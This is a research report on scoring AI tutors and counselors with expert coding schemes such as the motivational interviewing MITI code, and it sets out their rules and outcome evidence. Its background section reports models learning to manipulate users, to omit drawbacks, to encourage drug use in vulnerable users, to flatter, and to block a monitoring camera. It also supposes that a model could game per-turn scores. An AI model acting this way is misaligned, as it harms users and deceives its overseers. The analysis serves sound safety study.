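# Expert Fidelity Coding of Tutoring and Counseling Moves as Turn-Level Reward

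## Background: long-term benefit, short-horizon training and expert coding

AI tutors and AI counselors are language models that people talk to in order to learn something or change a habit. Developers train these models partly by scoring their replies, and the source of those scores matters a good deal. One possible source is expert coding. Since the 1990s, researchers have recorded human counselors and tutors at work, and trained coders have labeled what the practitioners say using a coding scheme, which is a written set of categories and rules. The proposal is to label a model's replies in the same way, one turn at a time, and use the labels as its training reward.

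An ordinary tutoring exchange shows why such a reward is wanted. A student working through fraction problems types "answer?" into the chat. If the tutor gives the answer, the student will be pleased and move on. The tutor could instead ask what the student would do first with the two denominators, which is slower and may irritate the student but may leave them better able to do next week's problems alone.

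Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, put roughly this situation to 1,222 paid online participants in three randomized trials. In the first, one group worked on 12 fraction problems with an AI assistant that already had the solutions, and the other group worked without it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set everyone the same three further problems. The assisted group solved 57% of them, against 74% for the others, and skipped 20% against 11%. That gap is probably too large, because the researchers dropped people who failed the early problems and the assistant could carry weak participants past this check. A second trial screened everyone before any help arrived, and the gap in solved problems shrank to 71% against 77%. In that trial 61% of the assisted group reported using the AI mainly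 to get answers. They did worst afterwards, at 65%, while those who had asked for hints or clarification scored 76%, about level with the unassisted group. (Participants chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so this last comparison is weaker than the randomized one. All the tests also came within minutes, not weeks.)

Help from an AI does not always have this effect. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high school students one of two GPT-4 tutors or no AI tutor. The plain chat version raised grades on practice problems by 48%, but after the researchers took it away, the students who had used it scored 17% below those who never had access. A version with prompts designed to protect learning raised practice grades by 127% and largely avoided the later loss.

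By default, a general assistant behaves like the plain version. In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) classified 14,637 replies that GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, gave to students in a university course. About 55% were complete solutions, about 40% were explanations, and 0.3% were hints.

Students do not necessarily want a tutor to give them answers. In the survey of 330 students in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), only 3% wanted a tutor to give the correct answer directly. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), students who thought the AI aids had improved the course outnumbered those who thought the opposite by 16 to 1, and one praised the tool for not giving homework answers right away. So a tutor can both please students and teach them. But what students reward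 when they are stuck may differ from what they want on reflection, and a thumbs-up button records only what they reward in the moment.

### Training by reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the basic training procedure. The model writes responses to a prompt, and developers rate them and update the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a rule that picks the next turn given the conversation so far, and the rating is its reward.

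A conversation has many turns, so developers must also decide how far the rewards of later turns should count in favor of an earlier one. The standard device is the return, a weighted sum:

return at turn t = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

Here r(t) is the reward at turn t, and γ is the discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1. A reward ten turns away keeps about 90% of its weight when γ is 0.99, but about 0.1% when γ is 0.5.

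As a hypothetical example, suppose a student rates each tutoring turn from 1 to 5, giving 5 when the tutor supplies the answer and 3 when it gives a hint. After the answer, the student gets stuck on the next problem and rates that turn 2; after the hint, the student manages the next problem and rates that turn 5. With discount factor γ, the return is 5 + 2γ for answering and 3 + 5γ for hinting, so hinting has the higher return when γ is above two thirds. A tutor trained to maximize return with such a γ would learn to hint from the student's ratings alone.

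This is a reason to set γ high, so that the model learns from people's later reactions, but the model's replies also change the person who does the rating. A later rating may be high because the student has learned something, or because the student has come to depend on the tutor or to expect less of it, and the return is the same either way. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a toy example in which a system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially hates this and scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at +100. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the policy with the highest return converts Bob. They also prove that in a simple class of such models, if the influenced person would on average give sufficiently higher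 rewards than the uninfluenced one ever could, a long enough horizon always makes the influence worthwhile.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) got the same kind of result from an actual language model trained on ratings from simulated users. Some of these users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who went ahead gave better ratings later in the conversation, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a problem such as a temptation to take drugs. When only 2% of them would reward encouragement, the model learned to identify those users from cues in their background and encourage them, while giving the rest proper advice. Because the users were simulated, these results show that training can produce this behavior, but not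 how often it would happen with real users.

Something milder happened with real users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model began to validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions, and the company started withdrawing the update three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. If Carroll and colleagues are right, that remedy has its own risk, because influencing people earns more reward over the long run.

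### Myopic training and what it gives up

Myopic training instead sets γ to 0, so each turn is reinforced only by its own reward. If a model softens somebody up in one turn to get a better rating six turns later, the later rating does not reinforce the earlier turn, so training does not push the model toward that plan. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed this kind of training in *MONA* as a defense against what they call multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a sequence of moves that its developers would not have wanted.

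Shortening the training horizon does not stop manipulation that is rewarded immediately. Farquhar and colleagues concede that their method cannot prevent sycophancy, because flattery can earn its reward within a single reply. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the therapy conversations were only one reply long, and the model still learned to encourage drug use because the user rated the reply immediately. The source of the reward therefore matters as much as the length of the training horizon.

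In the invented example, the answer scores 5 and the hint 3 at γ = 0, so a myopic tutor learns to hand over answers. A model trained only on immediate ratings has no incentive to do what helps weeks later. Carroll and colleagues argue that a model whose training horizon is shorter than N steps cannot learn any influence that takes N steps, whether that is teaching somebody a difficult concept or manipulating them. That limit might be acceptable for a film recommender, but it undermines the purpose of a tutor or counselor, which is to influence people.

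Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of ordinary chat models in *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO*. They argue that training on immediate reward discards exploratory questions that score badly at first but would have led to a better conversation. Their method looks several turns ahead and uses a reward that rises with a simulated user's willingness to keep talking. They note that a model can exploit this kind of reward, for example by asking meaningless repeated questions or forcing the user to stay. The reward would be a poor fit for counseling, which succeeds when the client no longer needs to come.

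### Putting the foresight into the score

Training can keep a short horizon and still encourage far-sighted behavior if an overseer judges, at each turn, how good an action will prove in the long run, and that judgment is the turn's reward. Farquhar and colleagues call this non-myopic approval. The judgment must not depend on observing what the action actually led to. In a toy world where an agent could block the camera that monitored it, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reports cheating in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training and none under this scheme. However, the model will learn only what the overseer can recognize as good, so it would not learn a brilliant way of teaching that no teacher would approve of.

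For tutoring and counseling, the proposal is to use practitioners' accumulated knowledge as the overseer, in the form of a coding scheme. Nobody can know in advance how a particular student will do months later, but teachers and researchers have watched many other students. If they have learned that a well-aimed question usually helps more than a finished solution, the scheme can assign the question a reward of 1 and the solution a reward of 0. The question then earns more even when the discount factor γ is 0. The student's reaction does not enter the reward. Any foresight in the reward comes from experience with other people, whom the model never met and cannot influence.

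Motivational interviewing (MI) is the counseling method with perhaps the best-developed scheme of this sort. Counselors use it to draw out a person's own reasons for changing a behavior, such as drinking less, monitoring blood sugar or entering treatment. Training, as described in the trials reviewed in *Motivational Interviewing to Improve the Uptake of Colorectal Cancer Screening*, covers open-ended questions, empathy, reflective listening (saying back what the client seems to mean) and ways of helping people through mixed feelings. Counselors are not supposed to argue for the change themselves, a restraint much like the tutor's. The main coding manual, *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015), lists giving the client reasons for change as a sign of poor practice and places most of the wisdom about change with the client. If a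 client mentions a spouse's complaints, for example, the counselor might reply "You are worried about your drinking" and wait, instead of listing the risks to the liver.

In tutoring the corresponding unit is the move, a type of act in a dialogue, such as a hint, a question that checks understanding, or giving the answer. *Tutor Move Taxonomy* (2026) draws on research going back to the 1970s that treats tutoring as a sequence of such acts, each meant to diagnose what the student understands, explain, prompt, give feedback or keep up motivation. *PIVOT* (2026) has seven categories and makes the distinction that matters for the student with the fractions, between scaffolding moves, which support the student's reasoning without revealing the answer, and answer-revealing moves, which give away increasing amounts of it. A last category invites students to reflect on their feelings. Other schemes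 grade the reply as a whole. On the five-point scale in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026), a polished full solution earns a 1 or a 2, and a short question aimed at the student's specific error earns a 5.

Researchers developed fidelity coding, which checks practice against a method, to solve a problem in clinical trials. If a trial of motivational interviewing (MI) finds no benefit, either MI does not work or the counselors were not doing MI, and without recordings it is hard to tell which. *Manual for the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC)* (Miller, Moyers and colleagues, 2008) dates the instrument to 1997 and lists its uses as documenting counselors' adherence in trials and giving detailed feedback to people learning MI. Trial researchers were slow to adopt such tools. *Clinician acquisition and retention of Motivational Interviewing skills* cites a review in which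 one of 14 studies had used a validated measure of fidelity. One reason was the work involved, since the MISC has more than 30 variables and covers both client and counselor.

The shorter Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI) was a response to that difficulty. Coders can apply it in one pass through a 20-minute segment, and it scores only the counselor. *Is a motivational interviewing based lifestyle intervention for obese pregnant women* evaluates a European trial in which practitioners recorded their sessions and the researchers aimed to code at least four from each practitioner. Moyers and colleagues also intend the code for use outside trials, for feedback in everyday practice and as one criterion in selecting people for training and hiring. Improving MI Practices' *Motivational Interviewing (MI) MI-Supervisors Five* teaches supervisors to code interviews so that they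 can give better feedback.

*Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2*, from CASAA at the University of New Mexico, describes the omission of change talk, the things clients say in favor of changing, as a drawback of keeping the MITI short. The omission is useful for a training reward. Moyers and colleagues also caution coders against penalizing a clinician whose client offers no change talk despite the clinician's efforts, so the score reflects what the counselor did rather than how the client responded.

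Still, a coding scheme has to meet a higher standard as a reward than as a supervisor's checklist. A supervisor hears a few sessions from someone who is mostly trying to help, whereas training uses the score repeatedly and moves the model toward whatever raises it. Whether a coding scheme is suitable for this depends on four questions. Do practitioners with higher scores have clients who change more, or students who learn more? Lee and colleagues found that the level of help students had received explained only one or two additional percentage points of the variance in exam scores, though nearly every reply was at the top two levels, which left little variation to learn from. Do independent coders, human or machine, give the same turn the same code? Can a measure designed for twenty minutes of conversation, and based partly on an overall impression, be used to score a single reply? And can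 a model raise its score without practicing any better, for example by ending every turn with an open question whether or not the person needs one?

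## How the motivational interviewing code scores a counselor

Coding a session with the MITI produces two kinds of score. Behavior counts tally particular things the counselor did, such as asking a question. Global scores rate the whole conversation from 1 to 5 on four dimensions, including empathy. Anyone rewarding a single turn has to keep the two apart, because coders assign only the counts to individual utterances. The current version of the MITI, 4.2.1, dates from 2015. *From Persuasion to Partnership* (Gates, Phythian and Britt, 2026), a review of MI for veterinary practice, still lists it as the latest and calls the code the most widely used standard in research and training.

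### The goal and the segment

Before listening, the coder writes down the change goal, meaning which behavior the counselor hopes the client will change and in which direction. Much of the scoring depends on this goal, because it determines what counts as change talk and what counts as sustain talk, which is anything the client says in favor of leaving things as they are. "I sleep badly without a drink" is sustain talk if the goal is to drink less, but doesn't affect the score if the goal is to take blood pressure pills every day. Coders are told the goal rather than working it out themselves, so the scheme takes the direction of the conversation as given.

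The coder then takes a random 20-minute segment of the recording. Random selection matters most in clinical trials, where researchers want to generalize from the segment to everything the counselors did. When Moyers and colleagues tried longer segments, coders' attention flagged and global judgments became harder to form. Global scores also become difficult below about ten minutes, and for conversations of two to five minutes Moyers and colleagues suggest using only the behavior counts. Gates and colleagues treat 20 minutes as the minimum for reliable scores, which they consider a practical problem for short medical and veterinary appointments. A single chatbot reply is much shorter than any of these conversations.

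Experienced coders listen to the recording once and try not to stop it too often, because stopping disrupts the overall impression they need for the global scores. Beginners may listen twice, once for the global scores and once for the counts.

### Ten codes for what the counselor says

A volley is everything the counselor says until the client speaks, so it corresponds to one chatbot turn. A client's "yeah" or "right" in the background does not end the volley unless it answers a question. The coder identifies the utterances in the volley, each a complete thought, and gives each at most one of ten codes. The table below illustrates the codes with invented remarks to a smoker who has told the counselor that his chest is tight every morning and that a cigarette is his only real break at work.

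| Code | The counselor… | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Giving Information | offers facts, feedback or a professional opinion neutrally | "Cravings are usually strongest in the first week." |
| Persuade | openly tries to change the client's mind or behavior, or gives advice without leaving the choice to the client | "You should quit before that chest gets any worse." |
| Persuade with Permission | does the same after the client has asked or agreed, or in words that leave the client free to ignore it | "You asked what I would do. I would start with the patch." |
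| Question | asks anything, open or closed | "How many do you smoke on a workday?" |
| Simple Reflection | gives back what the client said and adds little or nothing | "Your chest feels tight in the mornings." |
| Complex Reflection | gives it back with substantial added meaning or emphasis | "The one thing that gives you a rest has started to frighten you." |
| Affirm | points to a specific strength, effort or good intention | "You kept your promise to your daughter all weekend, and that took effort." |
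| Seeking Collaboration | explicitly shares power or asks for the client's agreement | "I have your lung test here. Would you like to go through it together?" |
| Emphasizing Autonomy | places the decision with the client | "Whether you quit, and when, is up to you." |
| Confront | disagrees, corrects, shames, blames, warns or questions the client's honesty | "You love your kids and you still smoke in the car?" |

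Small changes in wording can change an utterance's code. If a counselor gives a professional opinion that cardiac rehabilitation is the best choice for most people in the client's situation, Moyers and colleagues code it as Giving Information. If the counselor calls it the best choice "for you", the code becomes Persuade. If the counselor then asks what the client thinks of the option, the opinion and the question together are coded as Persuade with Permission and Seeking Collaboration. "You're having a hard time working out what she wants" is coded as a reflection when stated and as a Question when asked.

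Tone of voice can also decide the code, most often for Confront. In a training session from CASAA's *Miti 4 Coding*, a man facing his third drunk-driving charge mentions a friend who drinks twelve beers a night with no problem. The counselor replies that the man has no worries about drinking 50 beers a week. On paper this looks like a reflection, but CASAA codes it Confront. In CASAA's *Miti4 Coding Training Series*, a counselor tells a woman that she doesn't see any consequences from her drinking, and CASAA codes this similar sentence Complex Reflection. Moyers and colleagues tell coders to settle such cases by listening to the voice and considering the context. A chatbot's written reply has no voice, so coders have only the context.

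### Rules for counting

Each code counts only once per volley, so a counselor who asks four questions before the client can answer gets one Question. A volley gets only one reflection code, which is Complex if any reflection in it was complex and Simple otherwise. It also gets at most one of the two persuasion codes, so it can receive at most eight of the ten codes. This makes the behavior counts easy to break down by turn. The session total for Question, for example, is the number of volleys that contain a question.

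When in doubt, coders choose the more cautious option. If they are unsure whether to split a stretch of speech into two utterances, they count it as one. If they cannot tell a simple reflection from a complex one, they choose Simple, and between Persuade and Giving Information they choose Giving Information. If they cannot decide between Confront and a reflection, they assign no code.

Affirm, Seeking Collaboration and Emphasizing Autonomy are the MI-adherent codes, which mark behavior that motivational interviewing calls for. Coders assign them only to clear examples. Affirm is the default, Seeking Collaboration comes next, and Emphasizing Autonomy is the hardest to earn. Moyers and colleagues justify this order by saying that affirmations are easy for a counselor to give, while emphasizing autonomy is more difficult and matters more in MI theory. Other rules guard against inflated credit,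 for example by giving none for repeated praise.

Many utterances get no code, such as greetings, "okay, good", plans for the session, remarks about last week's session and small talk. Expressions of sympathy, such as "I know it's really hard to stop smoking", get no code either. Good MI practice often gets none of the three adherent codes, and Moyers and colleagues advise coders to credit it in the global scores instead of assigning a code that doesn't fit.

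### The four global scores

The coder starts each global score at 3 and moves it up or down according to an overall judgment of the segment. A segment with prominent examples of poor practice does not normally get a 5.

Cultivating Change Talk measures how actively the counselor encourages the client's own arguments for the change. A counselor scores 1 for asking only about the history of the problem, or for supplying the reasons for change instead of drawing them out. A 5 requires a marked, consistent effort to deepen, strengthen or prolong the client's change talk. Moyers and colleagues note that a conversation can score low here and still be empathic and clinically appropriate.

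Softening Sustain Talk measures how far the counselor avoids dwelling on the client's reasons not to change. A counselor with good technique can still score low if their open questions and careful reflections mostly draw out those reasons. When the client offers no sustain talk, the coder cannot know whether the counselor avoided provoking it or the client had none. The coder then gives the counselor the benefit of the doubt, and Moyers and colleagues accept that this occasionally produces a dubiously high rating.

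A counselor scores 1 on partnership for acting as the expert for most of the session, and 5 for sharing power so that the client's contributions substantially shape the session. Empathy covers the counselor's effort to understand the client's point of view and convey that understanding, but not warmth or sympathy. A counselor scores 4 on empathy for accurately understanding what the client has said, and 5 for also understanding what the client means but has not said.

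These dimensions can conflict within a session. CASAA's *MI Training Video* features a drinker known as the Rounder, whose daughter won't let him take his grandchildren anywhere because she fears he will drink and drive. The counselor's early replies include "You're pretty fed up." According to a question in the manual's appendix, the first 12 responses seem to acknowledge sustain talk, which then increases. Moyers and colleagues answer that counselors who try to soften sustain talk before they have built collaboration often fail, and that this counselor softens it well later. They want the coder to rate the session as a whole. Someone who scored those 12 replies separately could not know that they prepared for the later softening.

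### A worked example

Suppose the change goal is to drink less on weeknights. The client, Ray, first says that he drinks four beers most nights to switch off and is foggy at work the next day. After the counselor's first volley, he says it is bad enough that he needs to cut back during the week. After the second, he says that he tried last year and lasted four days, and asks what the counselor thinks he should do. After the third, he says he is not giving up Thursdays, when his friends come over. The table shows only the counselor's side because the coder codes only what the counselor says.

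| Volley | Counselor's utterance | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Four beers, most nights." | Simple Reflection, not counted separately |
| 1 | "They let you switch off, and you pay for it the next day." | Complex Reflection |
| 1 | "How bad does the fog get?" | Question |
| 2 | "The beers are starting to cost you more than they give you." | Complex Reflection |
| 3 | "You got through four days with no help at all. That took determination." | Affirm |
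| 3 | "I would keep two nights a week free of beer." | Persuade with Permission |
| 3 | "You know your own week, though, so the choice is yours." | Emphasizing Autonomy |
| 4 | "Thursday is out, then." | Simple Reflection |
| 4 | "But that much beer is hard on your liver, and you really should start tonight." | Persuade |
| 4 | "Which nights would be easiest?" | Question |

The ten utterances receive nine codes because the first volley contains two reflections and only the complex one counts. Two of the codes in the last volley are debatable. Ray had asked for advice, which counts as permission under the manual. That permission can last for several minutes, but it can lapse when the counselor changes the subject or becomes more directive. The remark about his liver does both, so Persuade seems right, though another coder might judge that the permission still held. The closing question could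 also be coded as Seeking Collaboration, but a coder who is in doubt chooses the plainer code.

Four volleys are far too few for global scores, so this example assumes that the rest of the 20 minutes went much the same way. It also assumes that the coder gave a 3 for Cultivating Change Talk, because the counselor moved to advice without asking Ray why he wanted to cut back, a 4 for Softening Sustain Talk, a 3 for Partnership and a 4 for Empathy. The summary scores are calculated with simple formulas. For most of these scores, Moyers and colleagues suggest thresholds for fair practice (basic competence) and good practice (proficiency).

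| Summary score | Formula | Fair | Good | Ray's counselor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | (Cultivating Change Talk + Softening Sustain Talk) ÷ 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Relational | (Partnership + Empathy) ÷ 2 | 3.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Percent complex reflections | Complex Reflections ÷ all reflections | 40% | 50% | 2 ÷ 3 = 67% |
| Reflection-to-question ratio | all reflections ÷ Questions | 1:1 | 2:1 | 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5:1 |
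| Total MI-adherent | Seeking Collaboration + Affirm + Emphasizing Autonomy | none | none | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Total MI-non-adherent | Confront + Persuade | none | none | 0 + 1 = 1 |

None of these formulas uses Giving Information or Persuade with Permission. Ray's counselor scores at least fair on every measure that has a threshold, but good only on complex reflections. If a second coder decided that Ray's permission also covered the remark about his liver, the non-adherent total would drop to zero.

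Moyers and colleagues say that the thresholds rest on expert opinion and lack validity data, although in an appendix they judge the evidence good enough to keep the two reflection thresholds from earlier versions. They set no thresholds for the adherent and non-adherent totals because they had no data. Eleven years later, Gates and colleagues still describe the thresholds as a product of expert consensus, and add that several studies found the client talk and behavior that MI theory predicts even when practitioners fell short of the thresholds.

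### When the counts and the global scores disagree

CASAA has published coded role-plays with simulated patients because recordings of poor MI are hard to find. In CASAA's *MITI 4 Coding Training Series Session # 7*, the patient, Denise, drinks about a bottle of wine a day, and her doctor suspects that it is damaging her stomach. The counselor makes 12 reflections, 7 of them complex, and asks 6 questions. Both the share of complex reflections (58%) and the ratio of reflections to questions (2:1) reach the good threshold. The counselor also has eight adherent codes and three non-adherent ones. Yet CASAA gives the session a 2 on all four global scores, well below fair.

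One exchange suggests why. Denise has refused to cut down to a single drink, but says that half the bottle might be reasonable. The counselor replies that some changes seem workable but that Denise isn't willing to cut back all the way to one. This reply is coded as a Complex Reflection, although Denise has just offered to halve her drinking and the reply ends on what she will not do. Denise then asks whether cutting back even a little would help her stomach. The counselor says it would, stresses that the doctor wants a bigger cut, and ends by telling her again that she isn't willing.

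The woman in the *Miti4 Coding Training Series* whose counselor told her that she saw no consequences had a similar session. The counselor made about 1.6 reflections per question, with 55% of the reflections coded as complex, and received global scores of 2, 2, 2 and 3. When the woman mentioned being fuzzy-headed in the mornings, the counselor replied that this wouldn't make her want to change anything. That reply was also a Complex Reflection, and it gave her an argument for not changing.

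In both sessions the counselor gets credit in the counts for each reflection, regardless of the direction in which it steered the client. The coder can account for that direction only in the global scores, which cover the whole segment. The counts and global scores do agree in the most extreme session, the one with the drunk driver, which has 13 Confront codes, 7 Persuade codes and a 1 on every global score. There are only three role-plays, and CASAA made them to demonstrate weak MI, so they aren't evidence of how often the counts and global scores diverge in ordinary practice. They do show that a counselor can meet the reflection thresholds while doing MI badly.

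### Where the MITI does not apply

Moyers and colleagues name three situations in which the MITI is of limited value, one of which is when the goal is not a behavior. If a client wants to become a better person, coders cannot reliably tell which remarks are change talk. Wanting to eat less and exercise more might be change talk for a client whose doctor has just told them they are overweight, but not for a client with anorexia. Even "making a decision about smoking" is a poor goal for coding, because "I hate being so wishy-washy" would count as change talk and "I need to quit" would not.

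Another situation is when the counselor does not want to steer the client in any particular direction, which MI practitioners call equipoise. The scheme can then give low scores to a counselor who is right to stay neutral. For example, a counselor who uses decisional balance, an exercise that explores both sides of a choice equally, should get a low score for Softening Sustain Talk unless later parts of the interview make up for it. The third situation is a conversation in which the counselor only intends to build rapport or settle on a topic. Partnership, Empathy and most of the behavior counts are still useful there, but the technical scores are not.

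An AI counselor would probably meet all three situations often. People ask chatbots whether to leave a job or have a child, and talk to them about bereavement. Many of these conversations have no appropriate change goal, but a reward based on the full MITI would still favor replies that pushed towards one. A developer would have to identify such conversations first and score them another way.

### The older code, which also covers the client

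The MITI's parent, the MISC, codes the client's speech as well as the counselor's. Miller (2000), in *Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC)*, told coders to go through each tape at least three times, and Houck, Moyers and colleagues, in *Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) 2.5*, keep three passes. On the first pass, the coder listens without stopping and gives seven global ratings, six for the counselor and one for how deeply the client explores personal matters. On the second, the coder splits both people's speech into utterances, and on the third, codes each utterance.

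The MISC has 17 categories for the counselor, some with subcategories, and separates things that the MITI merges, such as open and closed questions. Warning the client and giving an order each have their own code, and sympathy counts in the counselor's favor. Coders may use the same code more than once within a volley. They also mark whether each reflection leans towards change, away from it, both or neither, which would have exposed the problem in Denise's session.

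Each client utterance is change talk, sustain talk or neutral. Coders sort change talk and sustain talk into commitment, reason, desire, ability, need, taking steps and other, and add a plus sign if the utterance favors change or a minus sign if it opposes change. Remarks about the distant past are usually neutral, because only the client's present or future state of mind counts. Questions to the counselor are usually neutral too. If the counselor asks the client to rate their readiness from 0 to 10, answers below 5 are sustain talk, 5 is neutral and higher numbers are change talk.

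Ray's remark that the beers help him switch off would count as a reason against change, and his remark about the fog at work as a reason for it. His statement that he needs to cut back would count as a need for change, and his refusal to give up Thursdays as a commitment against it. His report of four beers a night, his mention of last year's attempt and his request for advice would all be neutral. Two of his four non-neutral statements favor change, so his percentage of change talk, a standard MISC summary score, would be 50%.

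The MITI is shorter but omits some of this detail. Moyers, Martin and colleagues (2005) built the original version in *Assessing competence in the use of motivational interviewing* by running a factor analysis on sessions coded with the MISC. Factor analysis groups measures that tend to vary together. They kept ten elements, which captured 59% of the variability in the MISC scores.

The MITI's tallies also lose the order of events, which the MISC preserves. A MISC coding of Ray's session would record that he said he needed to cut back right after the counselor reflected what he had lost through drinking and asked about it. It would also record that he refused over Thursdays right after the counselor gave a piece of advice and then reminded him that the choice was his. In one conversation, these sequences may be chance. With a few hundred coded sessions, researchers can test whether clients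 are more likely to argue for change after some counselor moves than after others.

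## Whether higher fidelity scores go with better client outcomes

Researchers have coded sessions with more than 3,000 motivational interviewing (MI) clients and followed many of them for months afterwards. The results matter for the proposed reward because, if clients of high-scoring counselors do no better than other clients, a model trained on the scores may learn to sound like a good counselor without helping people.

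### The chain from counselor to client

Miller and Rose, in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (2009), proposed that MI works through two branches. (Miller is the psychologist who first described the method, in 1983.)

- Technical branch: MI techniques → more change talk and less sustain talk → commitment to change → changed behavior
- Relational branch: empathy and "MI spirit" → changed behavior

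MI spirit means a collaborative manner that draws on the client's own motivation and respects the client's right to decide. The technical and relational branches can work together, and empathy may also affect outcomes through what the client says. The MITI has separate scores for each branch.

The relational branch came from a result Miller had not expected. He trained nine counselors in empathic listening and a behavior therapy for problem drinkers, and three supervisors ranked them by the empathy they showed in sessions. The ranking correlated at r = .82 with the clients' drinking six months later. (A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of variance the two measures have in common, here about two thirds.) After two years the correlation was .51. Nine counselors is a very small sample, and the supervisors were watching real sessions, so a counselor with cooperative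 clients may have looked more empathic.

In two early studies of the technical branch by Miller's team, the number of change-talk statements did not predict later drinking or drug use, although in the first study clients who resisted more went on to drink more. The psycholinguist Paul Amrhein then took the tapes from the second study and rated how strongly clients expressed themselves, instead of counting statements. Strong expressions of desire, ability, reasons and need went with strong commitment, but only a rise in commitment over the session predicted abstinence from drugs. In a later Swiss study of alcohol counseling in an emergency department, statements of ability predicted drinking a year later, but statements of commitment did not.

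Miller and Rose doubt that commitment language itself causes change. Repeating "I will change" a hundred times probably wouldn't change anyone, so such statements may only be a sign that a client has privately made a decision. Clients can also make them insincerely. In Amrhein's sample, 11% reported abstinence that their urine tests contradicted.

### What the pooled MI studies found

*The Technical Hypothesis of Motivational Interviewing* (Magill, Gaume and colleagues, 2014) was the first attempt to pool the evidence on the technical branch, combining 12 studies with 1,004 clients. *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) covered 36 studies with 3,025 clients, most of them drinkers or drug users who had not sought treatment. For the 2018 analysis, Magill and colleagues asked the original researchers for raw correlations and got them for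 34 of the 36 samples, which reduces the risk that disappointing results are missing.

In the table, MI-consistent skills include open questions, reflections and affirmations, and MI-inconsistent ones include confrontation, warnings and unsolicited advice. A positive correlation means that higher values went with better client outcomes.

| Link | 12 studies (2014) | 36 studies (2018) |
|---|---|---|
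| MI-consistent skills and change talk | .26 | .55 |
| MI-consistent skills and sustain talk | .10, not significant | .40 |
| MI-inconsistent skills and change talk | −.17 | not significant |
| MI-inconsistent skills and sustain talk | .07 | .16 |
| Share of skills that are MI-consistent and share of change talk | not tested | .11 |
| Share of reflections that are complex and share of change talk | not tested | .05 |
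| Reflection-to-question ratio and share of change talk | not tested | .03, not significant |
| Change talk and outcome | .06, not significant | about 0, not significant |
| Sustain talk and outcome | −.24 | −.19 |
| Balance of change talk over sustain talk and outcome | .12 | .16 |
| Empathy and outcome | not tested | .04, not significant |

The .55 correlation mostly comes from how much people talked. Sessions ran from 15 minutes to two hours, and a longer session has room for more reflections, more change talk and more sustain talk. Magill and colleagues accept that session length explains part of the two large correlations, but not all. The counts also include reflections whether they lean toward change or against it, as in Denise's session, so a counselor who reflects a great deal may draw out both change talk and sustain talk.

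Using proportions removes the effect of session length and lowers the correlation from .55 to .11, or from about 30% of the variance to about 1%. The results also vary by site. In one program for college drinkers, the correlation was −.28 at the first site and .18 at the second, so counselors at the first site with a more MI-consistent style tended to hear proportionally less change talk.

The two reflection measures matter most for the MITI because their thresholds are its best supported. Complex reflections have a correlation of only .05 with the client's share of change talk, and the correlation for the reflection-to-question ratio is indistinguishable from zero. These correlations cover the whole range of scores, so they do not rule out a change in outcomes near the thresholds, but they give no reason to reward a model for each additional reflection.

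The evidence for the second link, from client speech to later behavior, is a little stronger. Sustain talk predicts worse outcomes in both analyses, while change talk alone does not predict outcomes. The balance between the two has a correlation of .16 with improvement. If half of all clients improved and half spoke mostly in favor of change, that correlation would mean that 58% of those who spoke mostly in favor of change improved, compared with 42% of the rest. Magill and colleagues suggest that what matters is whether clients resolve their ambivalence. They do not conclude that counselors should stop clients from talking about why they like drinking, since exploring both sides is part of the method.

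Multiplying the two links gives a rough estimate of how large an effect the whole technical chain could have. If the client's balance of speech were the only route from technique to behavior, and nothing else distorted the figures, the correlation between a more MI-consistent style and a better outcome would be about .11 × .16, or .02. By the same reckoning, that is 51% of clients improving with a more MI-consistent style and 49% with a less consistent one. The chain is surely not the only route, and Magill and colleagues say that more must be happening in sessions than the theory specifies.

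The relational branch did worse, as neither empathy nor MI spirit predicted outcome, far from the .82 correlation that started the idea. However, average empathy across the studies was 4.3 out of 5, and few studies had therapists with only average empathy, so they were unlikely to show what happens when empathy is poor.

*Understanding the process of motivational interviewing* (2016), a review of 37 studies by Romano and Peters, was more favorable to the theory. It concluded that MI-consistent behavior makes change talk more likely and that client speech was consistently related to good outcomes. The review may have been more favorable because it summarized results as published, and published reports tend to leave out null correlations.

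### Adherence, competence and integrity in other therapies

Researchers have asked the same question about talking therapies other than MI. They distinguish adherence, the extent to which the therapist uses the prescribed methods, from competence, how skillfully and appropriately the therapist uses them. A third term, integrity, is the least settled. It combines the two with differentiation, meaning that the therapist avoids other treatments' methods. Fidelity is often a synonym for integrity. The MITI's behavior counts are closest to adherence, and its global scores are closer to competence.

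Webb, Derubeis and Barber (2010), in *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome*, reviewed 36 studies and found correlations with outcome of .02 for adherence and .07 for competence, neither significantly different from zero. Competence correlated more strongly with outcome in studies of depression and in studies that did not control for the therapeutic alliance, the working relationship between therapist and patient.

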